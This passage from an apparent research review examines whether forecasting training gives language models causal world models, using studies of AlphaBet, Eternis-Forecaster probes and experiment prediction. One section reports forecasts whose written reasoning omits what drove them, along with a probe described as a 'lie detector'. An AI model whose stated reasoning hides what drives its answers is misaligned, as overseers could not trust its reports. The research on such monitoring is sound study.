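On Forecast-Dojo, its accuracy rose slightly, from 41.6% to 42.8%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765. It made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Ye and colleagues think making fewer calls worsened the Brier score, since training on supplied passages didn't encourage the model to look for more. But on FutureX, it improved on both measures, with its Brier score falling from 0.612 to 0.583.

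The answer format may explain some of the difference. On Forecast-Dojo, the model gave one answer with a confidence level, and Ye and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among the other options. The test questions had about eight options on average. In an election with ten candidates, two might have a 45% chance each and the rest almost none. A model that names one of the two with 45% confidence is scored as if it had given the other about 6%. Its expected score is then 0.76, worse than the 0.59 it would get by reporting all ten probabilities correctly. FutureX used a different format, which may be why the method helped there.

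Even so, this result is some evidence against the idea that training on a wide range of news questions is enough to build a better world model. The model trained on fifty times as many questions as AlphaBet, drawn from a wide range of news, but improved much less. Practice at the whole task seems to have mattered more than the number of outcomes. The method may also have needed different settings for a larger model.

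### Levy's agent on a copy of the old web

Amit Levy's experiments led him to a similar conclusion about searching. His earlier models stopped improving once they had used the information in their prepared summaries, so he built a version of the web limited to what was available on a question's date. It included old versions of Wikipedia pages, a news archive, saved copies of websites, and Google Trends and financial data. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 to research questions with these tools cost a few thousand dollars.

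He also changed the reward from Polymarket's prices to actual outcomes. Training on prices had carried over poorly to other questions, and the new tools made training on outcomes stable. The agent learned from as few as three tool calls per question and still benefited from making ten when tested, so it had learned something about research that wasn't tied to a fixed routine.

Levy reports that the trained agent beat much larger commercial models, and that training improved it by more than the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were released about two years apart. If that is right, cheap, specialised training can add a lot of forecasting ability that general training did not. This would count against the strongest version of the pretraining claim, though the added ability could be research skill.

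The evidence is thin, however. Levy tested the agent on 100 past questions from Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament. If the difference between two models' Brier scores has a standard deviation of about 0.2 across questions, the average over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.02, so only a large gain could be told apart from chance. He also improved the tools and changed the training questions during the project, so it is hard to say how much the training itself contributed. To avoid leaks, he used a base model that came out before the test questions opened, and almost all the training questions had resolved by then.

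One version of the agent competed live in March 2026 and won a few hundred dollars. That is some evidence that the skill carries over to the real web, but Levy says the agent can't yet match the best systems, which search more and combine several models.

AlphaBet's exchange test is compatible with the importance that Levy gives to information. Having any articles improved the models' scores by about 0.10 to 0.14, far more than training did. Better articles produced only a fifth of the improvement from training, probably because GLM-4.5-Air was already a competent searcher. Levy's early agent, by contrast, had only Wikipedia to search, so each new source gave it information it couldn't otherwise reach.

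### What improves human forecasters

Psychologists had already asked a similar question about people. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments in which thousands of volunteers predicted events such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for the European Union. The organisers gave a randomly chosen group of volunteers a tutorial on probability, and put some volunteers into teams. Both improved the forecasts. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) estimated why they helped.

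They illustrate their three terms with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should answer 25%.

- **Bias** is a consistent tendency to go too high or too low. A forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%.
- **Information** is variation in the forecasts that follows the outcome. A forecaster who sees the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails.
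- **Noise** is variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. A forecaster who sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one will also say 50% or 0%, but for no good reason.

This split differs from the Murphy decomposition in how it treats overconfidence. It counts forecasts that are too extreme in both directions as noise, and only forecasts that are too high or too low overall as bias.

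Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) have since applied the same method to a language model in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained gpt-oss-120b, the model Mantic used, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions with news summaries, and repeated the training with different rewards. The table shows how much each component reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of the score without the tutorial, teamwork or training.

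| Change | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial for people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Tutorial for people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teamwork for people without the tutorial | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teamwork for people with the tutorial | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained on the Brier score | 5.75% | 3.70% | 0.44% |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained on the logarithmic score | 6.06% | 1.29% | 2.60% |

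The tutorial made individuals more accurate almost entirely by making their forecasts less erratic. This surprised its designers, who had meant it to correct biases. The tutorial contained no information about Serbia, and the estimated gain in information was zero. Teamwork added some information, probably because members shared what they had found, but it also helped most by reducing noise.

The language model improved most by becoming less biased. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and after training the model gave many more low probabilities, so it seems to have learned that most events in such questions don't happen. This makes it more likely that base rates account for part of Mantic's improvement, and perhaps part of AlphaBet's 0.035.

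But the gain in information is evidence for something more. Better searching can't explain it, because both versions of the model read the same summaries. With the Brier reward, the gain made up over a third of the improvement and was about as large as the gain in information from putting trained people into teams. The comparison with people is loose, since a tutorial is very different from practice on thousands of questions with known outcomes.

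Training with the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score produced about a third as much information from the same questions and outcomes. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with each reward, the Brier-trained models again had more information but also more noise. The two kinds of model ranked events equally well on average. Both gave a randomly chosen event that happened a higher probability than one that didn't 74% of the time, up from 72.5% before training.

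A similar analysis of AlphaBet's forecasts without articles would show whether any of the 0.035 comes from a gain in information. The method needs yes-or-no questions, so researchers would have to treat each possible answer as a separate question and account for the links between those questions. A reduction in bias or noise alone would suggest better habits. A gain in information would have to come from something AlphaBet knew about the particular events, and the test with invented names could then show whether that knowledge was recent news.

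## Eternis-Forecaster: what happens inside a trained forecaster

AlphaBet beat the model it was trained from even when neither had any articles, but forecasting scores can't show what training changed inside the network. Raphaël Sarfati, Pratyush Ranjan Tiwari and colleagues looked inside a different trained forecaster in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study by the companies Goodfire and Eternis.

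They studied Eternis-Forecaster, which Eternis trained from Qwen3 on the news questions that Chandak and colleagues wrote for OpenForecaster. Most experiments used a version with 8 billion parameters, and one set used a version with 32 billion. Goodfire's AI research agent ran the experiments with feedback from the researchers, who reviewed the designs, code and findings.

### Answers that were already in the articles

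Most questions came with several short news passages. Sarfati and colleagues had a language model check whether the passages mentioned the right answer. The 8B forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the passages mentioned it and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't, depending on the question set.

This fits the pretraining claim, which implies that a trained forecaster will rely heavily on the documents it receives. But some of the difference comes from how easy the questions are. If the news already names the next prime minister, the party has often nearly chosen her, and any careful reader would find the question easy. Researchers could isolate the effect of mentioning the answer by taking questions whose articles lack it and adding a list of plausible names that includes it.

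Most of the model's right answers probably weren't in the articles at all. It got about 37% of the questions right overall. If it was right 90% of the time with the answer in front of it and 30% of the time without, about 12% of the questions must have contained their answers:

0.12 × 90% + 0.88 × 30% ≈ 37%

On these figures, about 26 of every 37 right answers were names, places or dates that the articles never mentioned. The articles may have given clues, but the model had to supply the answers itself. That doesn't require much of a world model. For example, remembering who holds the relevant post may be enough to guess who will lead a delegation.

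### Removing articles and inventing them

Sarfati and colleagues then tested how the forecasts depended on the evidence. They took 354 questions that came with at least one article, removed the articles one at a time, and had the 8B model answer each version three times. Of the 1,303 removals, 460 shifted the average stated probability by more than five points. In 107 of those 460 cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated answers to the original question.

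If a forecaster's written reasoning leaves out what drives its forecasts, reading that reasoning is a poor way to look for a causal model. For example, a convincing paragraph about inflation and interest rates would be weak evidence that the forecaster used economics to reach its answer.

The 23% may be too high, though, because an average of only three answers can easily shift by five points by chance. If the stated probability varied by about seven points from one attempt to the next, chance alone would produce roughly as many shifts as the study found. In some of the 107 cases, then, the article may not have affected the forecast, and the reasoning would have had no influence to mention. The comparison of reasoning was also crude, since it measured the overlap of words and characters, which can stay high when a model changes its argument by altering one sentence.

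The opposite experiment, adding false evidence, had a much clearer result. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions, and the researchers added it to the real ones. The fabricated article swayed the forecast on 84% of the questions. The forecaster adopted and cited the false evidence on 81% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. On another 15%, it mentioned the article but was not swayed by it.

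A forecaster with a good model of a country's politics should discount some invented stories. Sarfati and colleagues found that their forecaster treated any plausible article as strong evidence, whatever its quality. But its training gave it little reason to discount articles. They came from a news archive, so relying on them had presumably earned it reward, and it had no way to check a story. A human analyst would also change a forecast after reading a false report from a trusted assistant. A better test would vary how plausible the fabricated event is. If a story about a small party suddenly winning a majority moved the forecast as much as one about a routine reshuffle, that would be stronger evidence that the model had little understanding of politics.

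### Forecasts without written reasoning

The 32B model often settled on an answer before it wrote anything. Sarfati and colleagues forced it to answer at once by giving it an empty reasoning section, then compared those answers with the ones it gave after normal reasoning, sampling ten each way. On 67% of the test questions, the forced answer matched its most common answer after reasoning. Its confidence with and without reasoning was also closely correlated across questions, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

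Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. In most of these failures, the model had initially given the right answer almost no probability. Reasoning can help a model choose between answers it already rates as plausible, but it rarely produces a new one.

The quick answers weren't mainly copied from the articles, either. Sarfati and colleagues sorted the questions by how widely the model's immediate probabilities were spread. In the third of questions with the least spread, the model was right about 56% of the time, but the articles contained the answer to only 16% of them. Even if the model got all of those right, most of its correct answers came from somewhere else.

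*Reasoning Theater* (2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, suggests how to interpret this. Boppana, Ma and colleagues tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b (the model Mantic trained) at different points in the models' reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, they could read the answer from the network's activity near the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond's difficult science questions, the answer became readable much more gradually, and in DeepSeek-R1 it did so at almost the same rate as the text revealed it.

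By that comparison, the 32B forecaster's answers to news questions look more like recall than solutions to hard problems. This counts against the idea that it uses its written reasoning to simulate how events will unfold.

However, a world model can work without written reasoning. The Othello network, for example, uses its internal board in a single pass through its layers. A forecaster forced to answer at once has still read the question and the articles, so it could have combined them with a model of party politics before answering. But it can't easily follow a long chain of consequences in one pass, such as a blockade that raises oil prices, which raise inflation, which delays an interest rate cut.

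Reasoning helps other forecasters much more than it helped Eternis-Forecaster. In Metaculus's tests of eight general models, the version with more reasoning scored better every time. Those models were much larger or newer, and the questions asked for probabilities more often than names. The gain in the Eternis study may therefore be small because its questions asked who or where, which left little to reason about. Researchers could check this by repeating the forced-answer test on questions that clearly need several steps of reasoning.

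### Confidence that a small classifier can read

Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers like those used to recover the Othello board, to predict whether the forecaster's answer would be correct. They trained the probes on questions with known outcomes, using a summary of the forecaster's activity across the prompt and the reasoning for each question.

The study tested probes on all 36 layers of the 8B model, with three ways of summarising the activity. The best probe used layer 21 and was based on how different parts of the activity rose and fell together. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the probabilities the model gave in its answers. When the model gave a confidence of about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time, so it was clearly overconfident after forecasting training.

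The researchers repeated the exercise on two Z.ai models with no known forecasting training, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet from GLM-4.5-Air. The researchers trained only the probes, on three answers to each of 3,945 questions, and left both models' weights unchanged. The table's ranking score is the chance that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

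| Model | Ranking: stated confidence | Ranking: probe | Calibration gap: stated confidence | Calibration gap: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

The GLM models stated their confidence badly, but a small probe reading their internal activations estimated it much better. Since the probe did not change the models, the information it used must have come from their general training. This suggests that a model with no forecasting training already represents part of what such training teaches, namely which forecasts deserve confidence.

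The fall in the calibration gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The probe learned from thousands of outcomes how often answers of each kind were right, while the models' stated probabilities were not corrected. Adjusting those probabilities with two constants fitted to the same outcomes might have closed much of the gap without using any information from inside the network.

The ranking scores are more informative, because such a correction wouldn't change them. For the GLM models, the probe ranked answers better than the stated confidence did. Some of that advantage came from reasoning that revealed a draft answer or probability early. After Sarfati and colleagues excluded those cases, GLM-4.5-Air's probe still led by 0.11, but GLM-4.7-Flash's lead fell to 0.055, which could be due to chance.

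The trained forecaster's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe did. We would expect this if forecasting training mainly taught the model to report information it already contained. But Qwen3 and GLM are different models, so Qwen3 may have been good at reporting its confidence before any forecasting training.

A probe can also get a good ranking score by recognising hard questions. In the Eternis study, probes applied at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, already scored about 0.76. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that probes on general models could predict from the question alone whether the answer would be right, though they did badly in mathematics. A probe may have learned only that questions about exact dates are harder than questions about host cities.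 Such a probe is useful for deciding when to trust a forecaster, but its score is little evidence of whether the model understands why governments fall.

The probe did respond to evidence about particular events. When Sarfati and colleagues removed real articles or added fabricated ones, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases, and in 78.5% of the 107 cases where the written reasoning hadn't changed. They therefore describe the probe as a lie detector, although the estimate and the stated probability could both reflect some of the same random variation between attempts.

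General models contain unexpressed information about politics as well. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) studied how seven language models represented political parties when given descriptions of voters in six national elections. Predictions from the models' internal activity were sometimes more accurate than the predictions the models wrote, though the advantage varied by country, party and model. Where the internal predictions were better, the models had more accurate information about voters than their answers contained, even though they hadn't been trained to forecast.

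### The missing comparison

The most direct evidence would come from running the same experiments on Qwen3-8B before and after forecasting training. Sarfati and colleagues list the original Qwen3-8B as a baseline but give no forecasting results for it. So we can't tell whether training made the model more dependent on articles, quicker to settle on an answer or better at estimating its own accuracy, or whether Qwen3-8B already had these traits.

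In mathematics, they do compare a model before and after training. They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B with a method that rewards correct answers and honest confidence separately, then tested it and the original on problems from American mathematics competitions. For each model, they compared a probe with the best measure of confidence available from the model's output, the probability it had given to the words it wrote.

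| Model | Ranking: output | Ranking: probe | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before mathematics training | 0.752 | 0.894 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3-8B after mathematics training | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.064 |

Training improved the ranking from the output by 0.113 but the ranking from the probe by only 0.035. The original model therefore already contained most of the information about which answers were right, and training made more of it visible in the output. The trained model's calibration gap was worse for the probe (0.143) than for its corrected stated confidence (0.125). This supports the suspicion that correcting the stated probabilities would have helped the forecasters too.

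Mathematics may differ from forecasting because a model can often detect errors in its own algebra but can't check its forecast of a vote before the vote happens. The two models also answered different prompts, and some of the probe's training problems had appeared in the mathematics training. Sarfati and colleagues warn against concluding that the underlying representations survived training unchanged.

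If the pretraining claim also holds for forecasting, a probe on the original Qwen3-8B should rank answers nearly as well as a probe on Eternis-Forecaster, while the original model's stated confidence should be worse. If forecasting training adds knowledge about events, the probe's score should rise with training. Both models would need to judge the same proposed answers to the same questions, since otherwise the trained model could score differently just because it had given different answers.

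The choice of probe could also mislead, because a linear probe might do worse after forecasting training even if the model still holds the information in another form. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe's ranking score for a small gpt-oss model reasoning at length was only 0.64, but a nonlinear probe reached 0.76. The longer reasoning had apparently changed the form of the information without removing it.

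### Changing the activity instead of reading it

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, as with the one-layer Othello network. *When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) found that a linear probe could decode information about time almost perfectly even though the model did not rely on it.

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, altered models' activity to study hindsight, the tendency of a model to use what it remembers about an event when asked to forecast it from an earlier date. (Bradford Levy is not the Amit Levy who trained an agent on a copy of the old web.) They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of many separate features, only a few of which are active at once:

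Activity ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Here *z*₁ is the strength of the first feature, *d*₁ is the pattern of activity it adds, and *b* is a constant. To steer the model, the researchers replace one feature's strength with a value they choose and let the network continue from there.

Merchant and Levy looked for useful features with old questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Each prompt gave the market's opening day as the current date. They counted a model's answer as aware of the date if it matched the outcome traders had favoured at the time, and as hindsight if it matched the eventual outcome when traders had favoured something else. They kept the questions on which four attempts agreed, then looked for features more active in one group than the other.

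In Google's Gemma 3 27B, this produced five candidate features, two for awareness of the date and three for hindsight. When Merchant and Levy changed them, only one proved useful, a feature that responds to phrases such as "by" and "before". Even changing that feature didn't reliably change the answers to the Kalshi questions that had led to its discovery. They suspect that the model had never learned which outcome the traders favoured, so it had no better answer to give when the real result was suppressed.

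The feature worked on two different tasks. In one, the model had to name three firms that a company might want to buy, about a year before a real takeover became public. In the other, it had to predict what would drive a drug company's growth in an earlier year. Strengthening the feature substantially reduced mentions of takeover targets and drugs that only became known later. The model kept at least 90% of its performance on general knowledge and science tests.

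This result is useful mainly for backtests. Reducing hindsight doesn't make a model better at predicting takeovers, and some features in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 appeared to reduce it only by confusing the model about the year. But the experiment identified a feature that affects how a general model handles time, and its effect carried over from prediction markets to takeovers and medicines without any forecasting training.

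It also shows why the correctness probes can't settle the dispute. Four of Gemma's five candidate features correlated with a certain kind of answer but were no use for controlling it. The Eternis probes found activity that correlates with being right, but Sarfati and colleagues did not alter that activity to test its effect. They also did not look for the state of the world that the questions were about, as Li and colleagues did when they read the Othello board from a network and then changed it.

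A similar test for a forecaster could start with something simple, such as whether a government has a majority in parliament. Researchers would train a probe to detect this in the model's internal activity as it processes articles about many countries, then change that activity so that the probe detects a minority government instead. If the model uses this information in a causal model, it should give the budget a lower chance of passing and an early election a higher one, while its forecast for a football match should stay the same. Running the test on Qwen3-8B before and after forecasting training would show whether the training created those connections or they already existed.

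## Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments can test a forecaster's causal knowledge without anyone looking inside the network. In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who reads a message or receives a payment. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so a difference in their later answers is an effect of the message or payment. News events are rarely randomised. Central banks, for example, cut interest rates when the economy is weakening.

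A forecaster can predict an experiment's result without a causal model, by recalling a similar study or applying a rule of thumb, such as that one leaflet rarely changes many votes. A test is therefore stronger evidence of a causal model when its experiments are new and unlike the ones in the training data.

### Which research idea will win?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two AI research ideas would work better in experiments. In a typical question, the model was given descriptions of two ways to get a chatbot to break its safety rules and had to predict which would succeed more often.

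Wen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract the ideas and results from papers at major AI conferences. They paired only ideas compared in the same paper, because results from different papers can differ for unrelated reasons. They counted the idea that did better on more benchmarks as the winner, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. This gave 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff of 1 June 2024. Students checked the test pairs against the papers in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

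The forecasting system was a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a search agent that summarised relevant papers from before the cutoff.

| Forecaster | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the search agent, before training | All 1,585 pairs | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuned system | All 1,585 pairs | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 45 difficult pairs about language models | 64.4% |
| Majority of five experts | The same 45 pairs | 48.9% |
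| Best expert on each topic | The same 45 pairs | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 33 pairs with unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

Wen and colleagues describe off-the-shelf models, including OpenAI's o3, as no better than random guessing, but GPT-4.1's score of 51.9% suggests that it already had some ability to pick the right idea. Models often favour whichever idea comes first, so each model judged every pair in both orders and got credit only if it picked the right idea both times. A model that guessed separately each time would score 25%.

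Some of the gain from training may therefore come from consistency. If the untrained GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in both orders on 70% of the pairs, it would have been right on about 74% of those. If training had taught it only to stick to a guess on the other 30%, its score would have risen to about 67%. On that assumption, 15 of the 25 points gained would have come from consistency and 10 from better judgement. The real split depends on how often the untrained model changed its answer.

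The 6,000 training labels carry at most 750 bytes of information, even less than Mantic's outcomes, so the training probably relied heavily on what GPT-4.1 had already learned from research papers. The same training raised the accuracy of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's stronger reasoning and more recent knowledge of AI, and describe their result as drawing out an existing capability.

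The comparison with experts is less decisive than the percentages make it look. The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right, and the experts' majority votes got 22. If both were equally good, a gap of seven pairs would occur fairly often by chance. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair. Still, the questions were hard, since most of the experts had published on the topics they judged and their majority votes did no better than guessing.

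### Checks for superficial cues

Papers usually report that their new method beats older ones, so a model could score well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues compared their system's accuracy on pairs where the newer idea won with its accuracy on pairs where the older idea won, and found the two similar. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas had little effect, but the system slightly favoured ideas with longer descriptions.

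They also had a language model propose hundreds of other cues, such as more advanced mathematics, and kept 289 that applied to a reasonable share of the pairs. The system averaged 81.3% accuracy on pairs where a cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% on the other pairs. For 34 of the cues, accuracy on the other pairs was below 62%. Several of these 34 reflected a preference for complex or specialised ideas.

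No single cue explains the result, but these tests examined one cue at a time, and a model could combine many weak ones. Wen and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out.

The unpublished ideas came from an earlier study in which researchers and an AI agent proposed new ways of prompting language models, and other researchers spent about 100 hours testing each one. The system can't have read these results. It got 21 of 33 pairs right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method, so a tendency to pick the existing method would also have raised the score if most of the new ideas failed.

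### Have newer general models caught up?

The closest test of recent models, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), used a different task. Five off-the-shelf models saw a working machine learning program, its score and a change to its code that an AI model had proposed, then predicted the new score. The test covered 288 such changes to programs from eight old competitions on the website Kaggle, such as one on identifying dog breeds from photos.

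The models predicted the direction of the change correctly 69% to 82% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, and its predictions correlated at 0.70 with the real changes. More reasoning helped the three strongest models, as it helped general models forecast news in Metaculus's tests.

So recent general models clearly have some ability to predict which changes will work, but they might not reach 77% on Wen and colleagues' pairs. Bansal and colleagues' task was easier in some ways. Half the prompts asked for a change that would make the program worse, and such changes may be easy to recognise. People have also written a lot about what works in old Kaggle competitions.

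Specialised training still seems to help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models at comparing research ideas. Bansal and colleagues also cite a study in which giving models records of past experiments improved their predictions, so models may get some of the benefit of training on outcomes without changes to their weights.

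When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one unit, the real change averaged about 0.8 units. For the other four models, the average was 0.6 to 0.7, so by this measure all five predicted changes that were too large. Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes, because a real change of one unit corresponded to a predicted change of only 0.61 units for Opus 5.5. Dividing the squared correlation by that slope (0.49/0.61) gives the 0.8 figure, and the other four averages were calculated the same way. A forecaster who is properly unsure will always predict less than the largest changes that occur, and someone using the forecasts has more need to know how much real change to expect from a given prediction.

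### General models and survey experiments

Social scientists often test a message by showing it to a random half of the people in a survey. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 such experiments with 105,165 American participants. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as people with various backgrounds would, with and without each message. The difference between the two sets of answers was its prediction of each message's effect.

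GPT-4's predictions of 476 experimental effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, matching or exceeding the accuracy of human forecasters. GPT-4 had no known training on experimental outcomes. In a later version of the study, published in *Nature*, the correlation remained high for experiments that were not yet public at GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, so memory of the results can't fully explain it.

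Another comparison suggests that the improvement came from general training. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked two OpenAI models to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and how people judge each other. The correlation between forecast and real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. This was one experiment, so the exact figures may not carry over to others.

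But a high correlation doesn't require the right effect sizes. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4 made roughly this mistake in the *Nature* study, where its predicted effects were around twice the real ones, according to Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), where language models also played the experimental subjects, a model's predicted effects averaged 13.2 times the measured ones. Such forecasts could help a government choose between two leaflets, but it would need the size of the effect to decide whether a leaflet was worth printing.

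Predictions can also correlate with results across many experiments largely because they distinguish strong treatments from weak ones. In the *Nature* version, the correlations were lower for 15 "megastudies", which test many treatments at once, though experts did about equally well on those. It probably takes more detailed causal knowledge to pick the best of 25 ways to reduce political hostility than to predict that a shocking story will have more effect than a change of wording.

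Results are similar for field experiments, which change something in people's ordinary lives. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics publications, though many of those results may have been in a model's pretraining data. Accuracy was lower for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

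### What training on people's answers adds

If pretraining supplies so much, training on experimental data might add little. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They fine-tuned two open models on 170 American experiments and tested them on another 40. Together, the experiments contained 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people and covered subjects such as politics, economics and psychology.

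For each question and condition, they compared the spread of the model's answers with the spread of people's answers. The measure, called the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one spread into the other. On a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the results for the unseen studies were:

| Source of the answers | Distance from people's answers (lower is better) |
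|---|---|
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 0.205 |
| The same model, told to reason first | 0.166 |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o with five example answers | 0.161 |
| Real answers, resampled at random | 0.125 |

Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 26%. (The abstract of the conference version gives 36%, which doesn't match these scores.) But before fine-tuning, the model did no better than an even spread, and telling it to reason first achieved about 70% of the improvement without any training. The model is also much weaker than GPT-4, so some of what training added may be knowledge that larger models already have.

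The measure is also a weak test of causal knowledge. Suppose people rate a policy 4.0 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, and a message raises every reader's rating slightly, for an average of 4.2. A model that predicted the non-readers' answers exactly and repeated them for the readers would predict that the message has no effect. Its average distance would still be only about 0.017, far better than anything in the table. A model can therefore improve greatly by learning how Americans use seven-point scales, without learning how any message changes their answers.

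Some results suggest that this happened. After fine-tuning, Qwen's accuracy in guessing about individual people fell from 72.9% to 69.5% on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Kolluri and colleagues explain that always guessing near the middle of the scale keeps guesses about individuals nearly right but misrepresents how much people differ. GPT-4o's answers varied less than people's, while a fine-tuned Llama model's answers varied almost exactly as much as people's.

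Fine-tuning helped most when the model had already seen the same experiment under other conditions. Llama 3 8B's distance fell by 71% on held-out conditions and by 49% on held-out questions. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that models may already understand how conditions change answers but misjudge the starting point, which seeing the same question under another condition corrects. That would be close to the pretraining claim. A simpler possible explanation is that the model copied the answers it had seen, since most conditions change answers only slightly. Comparing the model with a program that only copies would show how much it had learned about the conditions' effects.

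A more direct test would apply Hewitt and colleagues' method to a model before and after fine-tuning. If the correlation between predicted and real effects rose on unseen studies, the training would have added to the model's knowledge of causes, or at least improved its use of that knowledge.

### Why outcome training seems to matter more in AI research

Taken at face value, GPT-4 could predict survey experiments without special training, while GPT-4.1 needed 6,000 outcomes to predict AI research well. The measures exaggerate the contrast. If predictions and results both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation *r* means that the model ranks two randomly chosen results correctly with probability:

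1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

A correlation of 0.85 corresponds to ordering a random pair of results correctly about 82% of the time, and Opus 5.5's correlation of 0.70 on machine learning changes corresponds to about 75%. Wen and colleagues' pairs were probably harder than random ones, because researchers tend to compare methods that could plausibly compete. GPT-4.1 also lost credit whenever its answer depended on the order in which the ideas were presented. A fair comparison would use the same model and scoring rules for both kinds of experiment.

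Some difference probably remains, and one likely reason is the amount of relevant text. Novels, arguments and online comments record how people react to what they hear, so pretraining includes many informal survey experiments. There is much less text about whether one new training method beats another, and much of it comes from people promoting their own method. Outcome training could correct for that optimism by teaching the model which kinds of promising ideas tend to fail. This would be real knowledge about research, though it might be no deeper than an experienced reviewer's instincts.

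Similarity between training and test questions could also explain part of the gain. Wen and colleagues took both sets from conference papers, and the same older method could appear in many pairs. A model might learn that this method usually loses without learning why. The lower scores on difficult and unpublished pairs fit this explanation, but those samples are small. Kolluri and colleagues' 40 test studies were new to the model, but they came from the same American research programme as the training studies.

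If learning to predict real-world events builds a general world model, gains in one field should carry over to others. None of these studies trained a model on one field's experiments and tested it on another's. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success* leaves even transfer from language research to other parts of AI for future work. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tests prediction in neuroscience, but Wen and colleagues point out that its format is easier, because the model only has to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered results.

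Researchers could train one copy of a model to predict the results of AI experiments and another to predict the results of survey experiments, then test both on medical trials. They would also need to test a third copy trained on older facts in the same two-choice format, since learning to answer consistently could help in any field. If the first two copies predicted the medical trials better than the third, they would have learned something general about how experiments turn out.

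### Game worlds where the causes are known

Researchers can replay a saved game of Freeciv with one thing changed to see what the change causes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute uses such replays to test models. Models read a report on a game at turn 60, with tables of each civilisation's cities, technologies and money, and forecast the game's state up to 210 turns later.

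The benchmark can also test forecasts of what will happen after someone edits the saved game. In small trials, the researchers switched one civilisation to a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine models in the main comparison forecast the altered game slightly more accurately when told about the change.

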